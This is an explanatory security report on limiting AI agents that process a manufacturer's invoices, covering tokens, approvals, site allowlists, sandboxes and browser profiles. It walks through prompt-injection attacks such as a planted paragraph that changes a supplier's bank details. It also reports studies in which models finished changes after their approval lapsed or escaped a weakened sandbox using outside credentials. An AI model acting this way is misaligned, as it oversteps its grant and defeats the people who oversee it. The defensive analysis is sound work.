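| Every step of authority traces back to a person's grant | None | Partial |
| Delegation can only narrow permissions | None | None |
| Credentials work only for the program that received them | None | Partial |
| Credentials are short-lived | None | Yes |
| Keys rotate automatically | None | Partial |
| Revocation reaches the points of enforcement promptly | None | Partial |
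| A complete log shows any tampering | None | None |
| Software outside the model makes access decisions | None | Partial |

Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent instead of a model, CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code, and MCP by reading its specification. In the three frameworks, an agent under an attacker's control could carry out all four attacks they considered: misusing legitimate authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions, and exploiting a second agent with excessive access. The MCP specification offered partial protection against replay and none against the others. None of the frameworks claims to be an authorisation system, so developers have to add one. An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

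The MCP column is uncertain because the paper contradicts some of its ratings elsewhere. A separate comparison of standards rates MCP as lacking key rotation and revocation and as having partial logging, the reverse of the ratings above. In both comparisons, MCP has short-lived tokens and no rule that delegation must narrow access. MCP may be less secure in practice than in its specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by H. Zhou, X. Zhang and colleagues, which found that over 40 per cent of 7,973 live MCP servers exposed tools without any authentication.

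Their remedy is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. Each time an agent delegates work, the broker issues a new, short-lived token that has fewer permissions and is tied to one program. It checks every tool call against that token without consulting a model. The researchers generated 2,000 random scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. In every scenario, they assumed that an attacker had taken over a second agent. The attacker could reach all 8,100 actions when the first agent had passed on its broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

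The first number is the size of the environment the researchers built, and the second is the size of the task that each scenario assigned. A larger environment would have produced a larger reduction with the same broker. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and stress that reach under the broker stays the same however large the environment becomes. That is a fair claim about the design, but it isn't a measurement of any company. Their test used no model, and they have not connected the broker to the frameworks they criticise or released the code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

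The attacks on the broker itself are more informative. It rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens and withstood 11 planned attacks. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is no reason to leave access decisions to the model. A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the identity of the program it belonged to, so binding tokens to programs is only as reliable as the method of identifying those programs.

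In the experiment, the software that generated each scenario specified exactly which one or two actions the task required, but a company has to work that out for itself.

### Permissions taken from the task

Listing permissions by hand is impractical for a general assistant because its job changes with every request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that try to produce the list automatically.

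One of them, Conseca, derives the rules only from context designated as trusted, such as the user's request. An incoming PDF would not count, so the thief's paragraph could not widen the rules. MiniScope starts from the agent's proposed plan and selects permissions that cover it. Progent checks each tool call and its arguments against a policy and requires approval before the policy can expand.

A user's request seldom determines how the agent will carry it out. To check an invoice, the agent could read the purchase order in the accounting system or search the clerk's mail for it, and the second plan needs far more access. A system that grants whatever the chosen plan requires may therefore approve more access than the task needs. A model that selects the permissions can also choose too many. Zhou and Zhang note that the cryptography prevents only later expansion, so a grant that is too broad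 at the start stays too broad.

These systems look most useful for narrowing permissions that an administrator has already limited, because a bad guess can then do no more damage than those limits allow.

### A permitted edit that is still wrong

Suppose the manufacturer also wants the agent to keep supplier records up to date, because contact names and delivery addresses change often. The administrator grants it the "edit supplier records" permission in a token that lasts ten minutes, works only for this agent and identifies the clerk. When the thief's PDF arrives, the agent replaces the account number, and every check passes because the token permits editing a supplier's record.

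Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but that can be true only when the attacker wants something outside the grant. The broker checks the tool and the resource against the token, and it cannot check whether an account number is correct.

The simplest solution is a finer permission that covers addresses and contact names but not bank details. Many accounting packages may not offer one, and some agents will have to enter bank details for new suppliers. In those cases, where the details came from matters more than whether the agent may enter them. ToolFence, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks where sensitive values in a tool call came from. PAuth, which Dantuluri and Sundi describe, lets a server verify that a value follows from the user's task and that nobody injected it.

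Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that whoever decides on an action needs one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where the information behind the request came from. A mailbox appears in both records, because the agent is allowed to read it and anyone can write the text it contains.

A rule that trusted account numbers from known suppliers would not stop this thief, because he writes from the supplier's real email address. A useful rule would have to refuse account numbers taken from email and accept only those that an employee had confirmed by telephone.

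Actions that are each permitted can also add up to more than the company meant to allow. The clerk's bank login can release small payments on its own, and a misled agent using it could release forty of them. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a simulated company where five service roles, each an agent, can compensate the same customer. Each payment can be within the agent's own limit while the total exceeds the company's cap. A token that limits only individual payments cannot prevent this, so the bank or the accounting system has to keep a running total. Surapani and colleagues count such limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems.

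### Approvals that lapse before the action

An agent can also act on permission that has been withdrawn since it checked. At 10:00, the finance manager might approve a supplier's genuine request to change its bank details, then withdraw the approval at 10:05 because the supplier has called to correct a digit. If the agent checked the approval between those times and doesn't check again, it may save the wrong number at 10:10.

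*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a similar case in share trading. An order is approved and waits in a queue. The agent's trading limit then falls, but a program later in the process still submits the order because it was already approved. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and rejecting any order approved under an old number, and tested this in one trading set-up with a simulated broker.

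*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed. For instance, an OpenClaw user could approve a script, and somebody could rewrite it before it ran. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments that the approval window had hidden.

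He also tested whether models complete a change after their approval for it, or a condition of that approval, lapses during the task. The system prompt said the agent could make a change only while its approval and the conditions for it still held. Each model had 36 such runs under each of three arrangements, and the figures count the runs in which it completed the change anyway.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
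|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some runs under its cyber security rules. The three stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice that reached them. Giving models a way to check the approval's status was much less effective, because most seldom used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 34 runs out of 36 and Sonnet in 12, which explains much of the difference between them. When agents received no signal, some failures were unavoidable because their other tools could not show that an approval had been withdrawn.

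A company therefore cannot leave the second check to the agent. Santos-Grueiro moves it into the service that saves the change, and makes the check and the save a single operation so that nothing can change between them. The service must find an approval that is still in force, for exactly this change and for the current version of the record. In his tests, services that did this applied no unauthorised changes, and the extra check took under a millisecond on average. If a separate system holds the approvals, it can issue a single-use permit that the accounting system uses up as it saves. If the approval is then withdrawn, the permit may still work until it expires, so the manufacturer would want it to last only seconds.

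### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn these pieces into something companies can copy. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that proposed applying existing identity standards to agents. The center asked the public, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to a task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

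About 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages attached. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins such a project. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to start afresh.

On 27 October NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt. NIST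 concedes that current standards and products do not satisfy every principle.

The project plans demonstrations with commercially available products, followed by a practice guide with example designs and build details. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is more tentative and still invites comments, including on whether a demonstration is the best approach. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which federal agencies must now write in place of AI.) Galluzzo (2026) described the project as "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November. The manufacturer will have to set up its invoice agent before the guide exists, using whatever roles and tokens its accounting software already supports.

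## Limits on the sites, tools and networks an agent may use

If the accounting software has no role narrow enough for the invoice agent, the manufacturer can still restrict where the agent goes and which programs it runs. The usual way is to combine an allowlist, which names the sites, tools or commands the agent may use, with a blocklist, which names those it may never use.

Suppose the agent tries to open an order page on the bracket supplier's website. A program between the agent and the web checks the host, the part of the address that identifies the site but not the particular page. If the host is on the blocklist, the program refuses the request. Otherwise, it allows the request if the host is on the allowlist. If the host is on neither list, the program follows a default, which may be to refuse, to allow or to ask a person.

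Small mistakes in matching addresses can let the agent reach sites that aren't on the list. A program that only looks for the supplier's name somewhere in the address would accept `bracketsupplier.example.thief.example`, which belongs to whoever owns `thief.example`. The program also has to repeat the check whenever a page redirects the browser, because a permitted site may redirect it to one the company never approved.

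### Where the check sits

| Place | Who can change the limits | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions, such as "use only these sites" | The employee, and in effect anyone whose planted text the model obeys | Any planted text that works |
| The agent product, such as Claude in Chrome | An owner of the company's account with the vendor | Other agents, and the same agent under a personal account |
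| The browser, such as Chrome's limits on its own agent | Google, whose software sets them for each task | Other vendors' agents and programs outside the browser |
| The operating system and network, such as the sandbox of OpenAI's Codex | The company's administrator | Harmful use of a permitted site or command |

A list in the model's instructions is the quickest to write, but it works only as long as the model follows it, and models differ greatly in how well they stay inside a boundary. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in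 3.1 per cent. A company that relied on the model to stay within its limits would have had a much weaker control a few versions earlier, even with the same instructions. A rule in the browser or the network stays the same when the vendor replaces the model.

### Claude in Chrome's organisation lists

The clerk's browser extension checks sites itself. An owner of the company's Claude account can enter sites in an allowlist, a blocklist or both. According to Anthropic, the blocklist applies whatever the clerk's own settings are, and it adds to the categories Anthropic blocks for everyone, such as adult sites and sites with pirated content. In organisations that have enabled the HIPAA settings, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the extension cannot open any site until an owner allows specific ones or changes the default. Other organisations have this restriction only if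 they choose it.

On permitted sites, the clerk can allow one action, always allow actions on a site, or decline. Even on a site she always allows, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also lists actions that Claude may not take under any permission, including financial transactions, permanent deletions and "completing instructions from emails or web content".

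Claude cannot follow that last prohibition literally and still do the job, because even a request to quote a reference number is an instruction in an email. The prohibition covers text like the thief's paragraph, but the guide does not explain which prohibitions software enforces and which depend on the model's training. Anthropic's two pages also conflict on sensitive data: one prohibits Claude from entering it, and the other allows this with the user's explicit permission. An administrator should try both cases in a test account before relying on either.

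The browser in Claude's desktop app has separate settings, so an owner shouldn't assume that the extension's list covers it.

### An allowlist for the invoice agent

With invented addresses, the manufacturer's list could look like this.

| Host | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.manufacturer.example` | Allow | Invoices arrive here |
| `books.ledger.example` | Allow | The accounting system |
| `orders.bracketsupplier.example`, and one entry for each other supplier | Allow | Orders and deliveries |
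| `bank.example` | Block | The clerk uploads the payment batch herself |
| Everything else | Refuse | No invoice work needs it |

Leaving out the bank means the agent prepares the batch in the accounting system and the clerk uploads it, which takes her a few minutes a week. This follows Anthropic's advice against using the extension for banking. But Anthropic also advises against using it to open work accounts that contain sensitive company data, and the accounting system is such an account.

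The list gives these results when the agent attempts some useful and some harmful actions:

| Attempted action | Result | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the bracket supplier's order page | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open the thief's website with the customer list in the address | Refused | Refused |
| Open the bank's website | Refused | Refused |
| Sign in to a supplier's site through a Microsoft account | Refused | Allowed |
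| Replace a supplier's account number | Allowed | Refused |
| Email the customer list to the thief | Allowed | Refused |
| Cancel an order on a supplier's website | Allowed | Refused |

A new list of allowed sites often blocks sign-ins, because many sites pass the login to another host and the administrator may not notice until the agent gets stuck. A wildcard, an entry that covers a whole family of hosts, can fix this but may admit too much. If a supplier keeps its order pages on a shared hosting service, a wildcard for that service also admits every other customer's pages, including any that a thief puts there by becoming a customer.

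The changed account number gets through because the list applies to whole sites. The agent reads and rewrites a supplier's record on the same site, just as the clerk views a statement and releases a payment at the same bank. A control that allows one action and blocks the other has to examine individual requests within the site. ceLLMate, the research system that applies its rules to messages between browser and website, does this, but Christodorescu and colleagues explain that it depends on information from each website's developers, so the manufacturer would need its accounting vendor to cooperate.

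Trusted sites also contain text written by strangers. Anthropic advises users to start with sites they trust and avoid those with content from unknown people, but a mailbox fits both descriptions. The accounting system stores whatever suppliers write in their invoice descriptions. An administrator who allows a host is therefore approving only the site's operator, even though other people write on it.

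Data can leave through the same sites. The agent can email the customer list to the thief because webmail is on the allowlist. A message form on the bracket supplier's website might also work, since the thief already controls a mailbox there.

### Chrome's limits for each task

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's software automatically sets limits for the Gemini agent in Chrome, separately for each task. The limits apply to origins. An origin is a combination of protocol, host and port, and usually amounts to one website. Chrome has long kept origins apart, so that a script on one site cannot read a user's mail on another. An agent that reads on one site and types on another can undo this separation.

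When Chrome's agent proposes origins to use, a gating function decides which are relevant to the task and sorts them into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Chrome withholds content from all other origins from the model, including their ads on permitted pages. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so text planted on a page cannot persuade it to add an attacker's site.

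Before Chrome's agent opens a new origin, or follows a page's redirect to one, a model also checks whether the move fits the task. Any address the agent's model writes itself must be a known, public one. Otherwise, the agent could leak data by opening a page, because it could put customers' names at the end of the address and the server would receive them with the request.

A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the page's content, and can approve or veto the action. After a veto, it gives feedback to the model that plans the agent's steps. After repeated failures, the agent can return the task to the user.

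Google proposes using this agent for invoice work, and *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) gives the example of signing in to several billing sites to collect and reconcile PDF invoices. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to process the week's invoices and it reads the thief's PDF. The critic has a fair chance of vetoing a new account number in the supplier's record, because the clerk's request mentions no such change. It would be much less likely to catch an inflated total, because entering totals is part of the task and a critic that cannot read the PDF or the purchase order has nothing to compare the figure with.

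Separating reading from acting could protect the mailbox if the agent could read messages but not send them. Google's first version omitted this separation and tracked only the origins where the agent may act, so that Google could learn how the limits affected real tasks. In August 2026 Berschadski still described the limits on origins as an extension in progress. Even the full design may not help with webmail, because opening a message usually takes a click, and permission to click on the site also covers the "Send" button.

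For that case Chrome asks the user before the agent opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. These checks are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. Recognising that a click will send a message or complete a purchase is harder, and Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" before such clicks. Google tests the whole system with automatically generated malicious sites and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaches, but neither Parker nor Berschadski publishes a success rate.

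### How OpenAI restricts Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on an employee's computer, as Claude Code does. In May, OpenAI (2026) described how it restricts Codex for its own staff. Most of the limits are enforced outside the model.

The innermost layer is the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex relies on the operating system to enforce it, using Seatbelt on macOS and, by default, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. The operating system blocks commands from writing outside the project folder, whatever text the model has read. Commands also have no network access by default. Inside the project, the folder that can hold Codex's settings stays read-only, so a misled agent cannot loosen its restrictions by editing those settings.

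If an administrator turns on network access for Codex, a proxy can limit where the traffic goes, including traffic from scripts and programs that a command starts. A rule that blocks a domain always overrides one that allows it. In wildcard rules, one asterisk before a domain covers its subdomains but not the domain itself, and two asterisks cover both. The proxy and the network have separate switches, so Codex can reach any site if the network is on and the proxy is off.

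OpenAI's own policy allows expected destinations, such as Microsoft's sign-in host, and blocks unwanted ones, such as Pastebin, where anyone can post text for others to read. It also requires approval for unfamiliar domains, which gives more protection than blocking Pastebin, since thousands of sites accept pasted text. For web searches, OpenAI's staff use only the company's stored copies of pages, which reduces the chance that Codex reads a newly published attack.

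A permitted domain name can still lead to a forbidden address. Computers find a host by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of a permitted name returns a harmless address when the proxy checks the name, then an address inside the company's network when the program connects. Codex blocks names that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI calls the check a best effort and recommends further network controls where hostile DNS is a concern.

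Unlike a site list, command rules can distinguish reading from changing. OpenAI's engineers may let Codex list and view proposed changes on GitHub without approval, but that rule doesn't cover commands that alter something there. If the manufacturer's accounting system had a command-line tool, the administrator could likewise allow the command that creates a draft invoice and require approval for the one that edits a supplier.

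Such a rule matches only the beginning of a command. An agent with the accounting key and a connection to the accounting system could write a short script that makes the same edit without using the restricted command. OpenAI's arrangement suggests a way to prevent this. Approved commands run outside the sandbox, and login tokens stay in the operating system's protected store instead of in ordinary files. If the accounting host isn't on the sandbox's own network allowlist, a script the agent writes can't reach it.

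Employees could otherwise remove these limits by switching the sandbox off, so OpenAI's administrators set them in requirements that users cannot override. The requirements allow the "read only" and "write within the workspace" modes but not full access, and they apply to the desktop app, the command line and the code editor extension. OpenAI tracks how often the network sandbox blocks a request or triggers a prompt about one, but it has not published the numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much ordinary work the limits interrupt or whether they have stopped an attack.

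### Who approves, and what they see

When a rule requires approval, the wording and timing of the request matter a great deal. In Claude in Chrome's manual mode, Claude first presents a plan listing the sites it will use and the steps it will take. The clerk would see her webmail, the supplier's site and the accounting system, and she would be right to approve. The plan cannot mention new bank details because the agent has not yet opened the PDF. Claude asks again before it enters potentially sensitive information, so whether she learns of the change depends on whether the product treats a supplier's account number as sensitive.

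Codex prompts the developer for approval when a command would leave the sandbox. The developer can approve it once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Approving the type of action saves time, but it also covers later commands that the developer hasn't read.

Anthropic's permissions guide, Parker's account of Chrome and OpenAI's Codex documentation all explain when a person has to approve something, but none reports how often people approve without reading. The number of requests alone is reason for concern. If the manufacturer receives 300 invoices a month and the agent asks five questions about each, the clerk answers 1,500 questions. At 20 seconds each, that takes more than eight hours. Nearly every correct answer is yes, so a clerk who has stopped reading gets the same results as a careful one until the thief's invoice arrives. A company can measure the problem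 the way it tests staff with fake phishing emails, by inserting a few requests that staff ought to refuse and counting the approvals.

Several products now let a second model, rather than the user, approve an agent's actions. Claude in Chrome's automatic mode reviews each action, blocks those it judges unsafe and goes back to asking the user if the blocks continue. This mode is the default in the extension's newer side panel, although Anthropic suggests manual approval for work that involves money. Another setting skips both user approval and automatic review. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run.

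Codex has a similar reviewer, which looks for data leaving the company, any attempt to find credentials, destructive actions and lasting damage to security. It can let low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed and always refuses critical ones. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run. The reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, so actions the sandbox permits run without review.

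A model doesn't become less attentive after many requests, but text can mislead it as it misleads the agent. Giving it more context therefore involves a trade-off. Codex's reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, which helps it determine what the user authorised but may also expose it to planted text. Chrome's critic receives almost nothing an attacker could have written, but this also prevents it from recognising a wrong total. Neither vendor gives figures that would allow a comparison.

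### How often prompt injection succeeds

Anthropic publishes success rates for attacks on the agent itself. On its safety page for Claude in Chrome, it reports a rate of less than 0.08 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8 with the extension's safeguards, in an internal test that combines techniques already known to work.

At that rate an attacker who keeps trying has reasonable prospects. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.0008 and *n* = 1,000:

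1 − 0.9992¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.449 = 0.551

That is about 55 per cent. The rate is an upper limit, so the true figure for this test would be somewhat lower.

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's own data show how far the formula can mislead. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the test report published with the model), dated 1 September 2026, describes an attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan. The firm trained the tool against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. With safeguards on, 2.05 per cent of attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 98 per cent of the scenarios, or 39 of the 40. Instead, all the successes fell in 18 scenarios, and the other 22 withstood every attempt.

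An invented case shows why clustering matters. Suppose an attack works 4 per cent of the time at one company in fifty, because of how that company is set up, and never works at the others. The average success rate is 0.08 per cent. A thief who makes 1,000 attempts against one company chosen at random has only about a 2 per cent chance of success, which is roughly the chance that he has picked a vulnerable company, since 1,000 attempts there would almost certainly succeed. If he instead makes one attempt at each of 1,000 companies, his chance of at least one success is back at 55 per cent. The formula therefore describes mass mailing better than a long campaign against the manufacturer. Even in mass mailing, the attempts may not be independent, since the same email to the same model will tend to work in many places or in none.

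An attacker can learn from failures and write a better paragraph, which raises the chance that the next attempt succeeds. But repeated attempts also make it more likely that somebody notices and blocks the sender.

| Test | Model | Safeguards against injection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known techniques combined, browser extension | Opus 4.8 | On | Under 0.08% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | Off | 0.1% in one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
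| Trained attacker, 40 coding scenarios | Fable 5.1 | Off | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios |
| The same | Fable 5.1 | On | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| The same | Opus 5 | On | 0.39% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| The same | Sonnet 5 | On | 0.09% of attempts, 5 scenarios |

In the rows for the trained attacker, the safeguards cut the number of successful attempts by 78 per cent but the number of breached scenarios by only 42 per cent, so they hinder a persistent attacker less than the rate per attempt suggests. Anthropic points out that the test favours the attacker, who knows the scenarios in advance and can retry freely. Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, resisted this attacker better than Fable 5.1, the most capable model.

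The Gray Swan benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes. From the entries, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models. According to Anthropic's card, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2 per cent for the best model from another company and between 24 and 53 per cent for most others. It's unclear whether those models had safeguards on, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is probably too large for safeguards to explain.

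The same model scores differently when the attacks change. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts for Opus 5. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model, after the company added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports. A buyer comparing two models should therefore take both rates from the same edition of the test.

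Older rates show how quickly the models have improved. In late 2025 Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 10.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 with improved ones, and Anthropic still considered 1 per cent a meaningful risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test from that period, attackers beat Opus 4.5 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within 100.

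By July 2026, The Decoder had reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. This is strong evidence about those scenarios, but the failure rate across a wider set of similar ones could still be about 2 per cent. According to the September card, the attacks in Anthropic's browser test were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so attackers who had practised on the newer model might do better.

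Much of the protection comes from the software around the model. VentureBeat reports that professional attackers succeeded about 31 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 as a browser agent without safeguards. Anthropic's page gives a rate of less than 0.08 per cent for the same model in a different test with the safeguards on. A company that builds its own browser agent on a vendor's model should not expect the lower rate unless it adds comparable safeguards.

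Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and, in November, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. For routine invoices, a company may prefer a cheaper model such as Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October for quick, repetitive work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 matched the larger models in some tests but resisted attacks less well than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it controlled a screen.

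Fable 5.1 was also more vulnerable when it worked by looking at a screen and clicking. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1 per cent of those cases, compared with 0.0 per cent when it used tools. The clerk's extension works much more like the screen-based setup, since it takes screenshots of her tabs and clicks in them. An invoice agent that reads the mailbox and creates drafts through tools would avoid the setting in which these models have done worst, and an administrator could leave the tool that edits suppliers off its list.

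## Separate browser profiles, accounts and machines for different levels of risk

Suppliers' order pages seldom come with tools for agents, so the invoice agent will still need a browser for part of its work. It can use every account signed in to that browser. The manufacturer can reduce the number of accounts within the agent's reach by giving it its own browser profile, its own account on the computer, or its own computer. Security engineers call this segmentation: keeping accounts, profiles, machines or networks apart so that a failure in one does not spread.

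Anthropic recommends the simplest form of separation to users of Claude in Chrome, which is a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. This advice rests on reasoning, as no published test seems to compare agents in shared and separate profiles. Researchers have, however, measured how agents behave in a browser that is already signed in.

### What profiles on one computer share

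A browser profile is a separate set of cookies, saved logins, history and extensions within one browser. A new profile isn't signed in to anything, and the accounting system treats it as a different visitor. The clerk can therefore work under her own name in one profile while the agent works as "invoice-agent" in another. In a single profile, signing in to one account would normally sign out the other.

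On disk, a browser profile is only a folder. *User Data Directory*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that each profile is a subfolder of one user data directory, which by default is stored among the user's own files. On Windows, a user called Alice has her first Chrome profile at `C:\Users\Alice\AppData\Local\Google\Chrome\User Data\Default` and her second in the folder next to it.

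Both profiles run under the same operating system user, so any program the clerk starts can open both profile folders. Both save to the same Downloads folder unless she changes the setting. Chrome encrypts cookies and saved passwords, but it uses the same key for all profiles in the same data directory. The profiles also share a network connection, so a system that trusts the clerk's laptop because it is in the office trusts both profiles equally.

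An incognito window provides less separation than a separate browser profile. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that an incognito window doesn't isolate accounts if the extension and login state are still available there.

### What an agent in one profile can reach in another

Suppose the clerk keeps her bank and her own mail in profile B and runs the agent in profile A.

If the agent is an extension, Chrome confines it fairly well. An extension in profile A can get only A's tabs and cookies from the browser. If planted text sends the agent to the bank's website, the browser has no session cookie to send, so the bank shows its login page. The extension can't open B's folder either, because Chrome doesn't give extensions general access to the computer's files.

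Using the same accounts in both profiles can reconnect them. If she signs in to Chrome itself with the same Google account in A and B, Chrome may synchronise her saved passwords and extensions between them. Her Claude account also links the profiles, because Anthropic saves side-panel sessions, including screenshots, to her history. If Claude captures a supplier's prices in one profile, they are available wherever she signs in to Claude, including on other devices.

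An agent that runs commands, such as Claude Code, is much harder to confine because it runs under the clerk's user account, which owns both profile folders. It can read B's history and bookmarks, which Chrome does not encrypt, and any bank statement she has downloaded.

B's cookies have better protection. Google's *Improving security of Chrome cookies* (2024) explains that Chrome on Windows used to rely on a Windows encryption service that protects data from other users of the computer, but not from programs the same user runs. Infostealers, malware that collects logins, exploited this. Chrome 127 added App-Bound Encryption. When Chrome stores a cookie, a service with system privileges writes Chrome's identity into the encrypted data. The service later decrypts the cookie only if the program requesting it is Chrome.

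To read B's cookies, a program must now gain system privileges or insert code into Chrome, and Google expects security software to detect either more easily. The protection works best when employees are not administrators of their own computers, because otherwise a program can request the higher privileges. On macOS, the Keychain already tied data to an application in a similar way. On Linux, Chrome stores its secrets through a system wallet, and Google announced no equivalent change.

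Attackers responded by getting the cookies through Chrome itself. Remote debugging, a feature for developers, lets another program control the browser and read its data. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reports that attackers increasingly used it after App-Bound Encryption arrived. Since version 136, Chrome has ignored the command-line switches for remote debugging when they target the default data directory. A program has to name a different directory, which uses a different encryption key, so a misled agent can't restart the clerk's browser in debugging mode and collect her sessions. However, Chrome for Testing, a version for automated tests, still accepts the switches for the default directory, so nobody should use it to sign in to company accounts.

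In December 2025 Google added a way for users to grant this access deliberately, by letting coding agents attach to a running browser through a tool server for Chrome. According to Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025), the user must first turn on remote debugging. Chrome then asks for permission at every connection and shows a banner while the connection lasts. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* warns that if the user presses "Allow", the agent can read all the data in that profile, including cookies and open tabs.

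An agent that can run commands can also use profile B's session without access to its cookies. It can start Chrome in profile B and open an address there, and Chrome will send the request with B's cookies. The agent can't read the page unless it can also see the screen. If it can control the screen and keyboard as well, it can do whatever the clerk can do in B.

Separate profiles are therefore a useful limit on a browser extension and a poor one on an agent that runs commands.

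### Three levels for the invoice work

The manufacturer could sort the clerk's work into three levels, each with its own profile.

| | Public browsing | Routine internal work | Payments and administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Look up a new supplier's address and tax number | Read invoices, check orders, create drafts | Change bank details, upload the payment batch, manage users |
| Accounts signed in | None | Invoice mailbox, supplier websites and accounting system, under the agent's own logins where possible | The clerk's own mailbox, the accounting system with her full role, the bank |
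| Extensions | The agent | The agent and a password manager | Password manager only |
| Saved passwords | None | Supplier logins only | Bank and administrator logins, in a password manager that locks when idle |
| Agents | Allowed | Allowed on listed sites | Not allowed |

The clerk's own email belongs in the same browser profile as payments because it receives password-reset links for other services. A stricter company would give the bank its own profile, so that a phishing link in her email doesn't open in the same profile as a bank session.

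Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks*, goes further and advises companies to keep email out of agent profiles. He works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, but the attack he describes supports the advice. Researchers showed at a security conference that a single request to summarise an inbox could make Claude in Chrome leak the user's mail, share files from Google Drive and take over Slack and other accounts, all of which were within the agent's reach. The invoice agent can't work without email, so the manufacturer's compromise is a mailbox that contains only invoices and can't be used to reset any other account's password.

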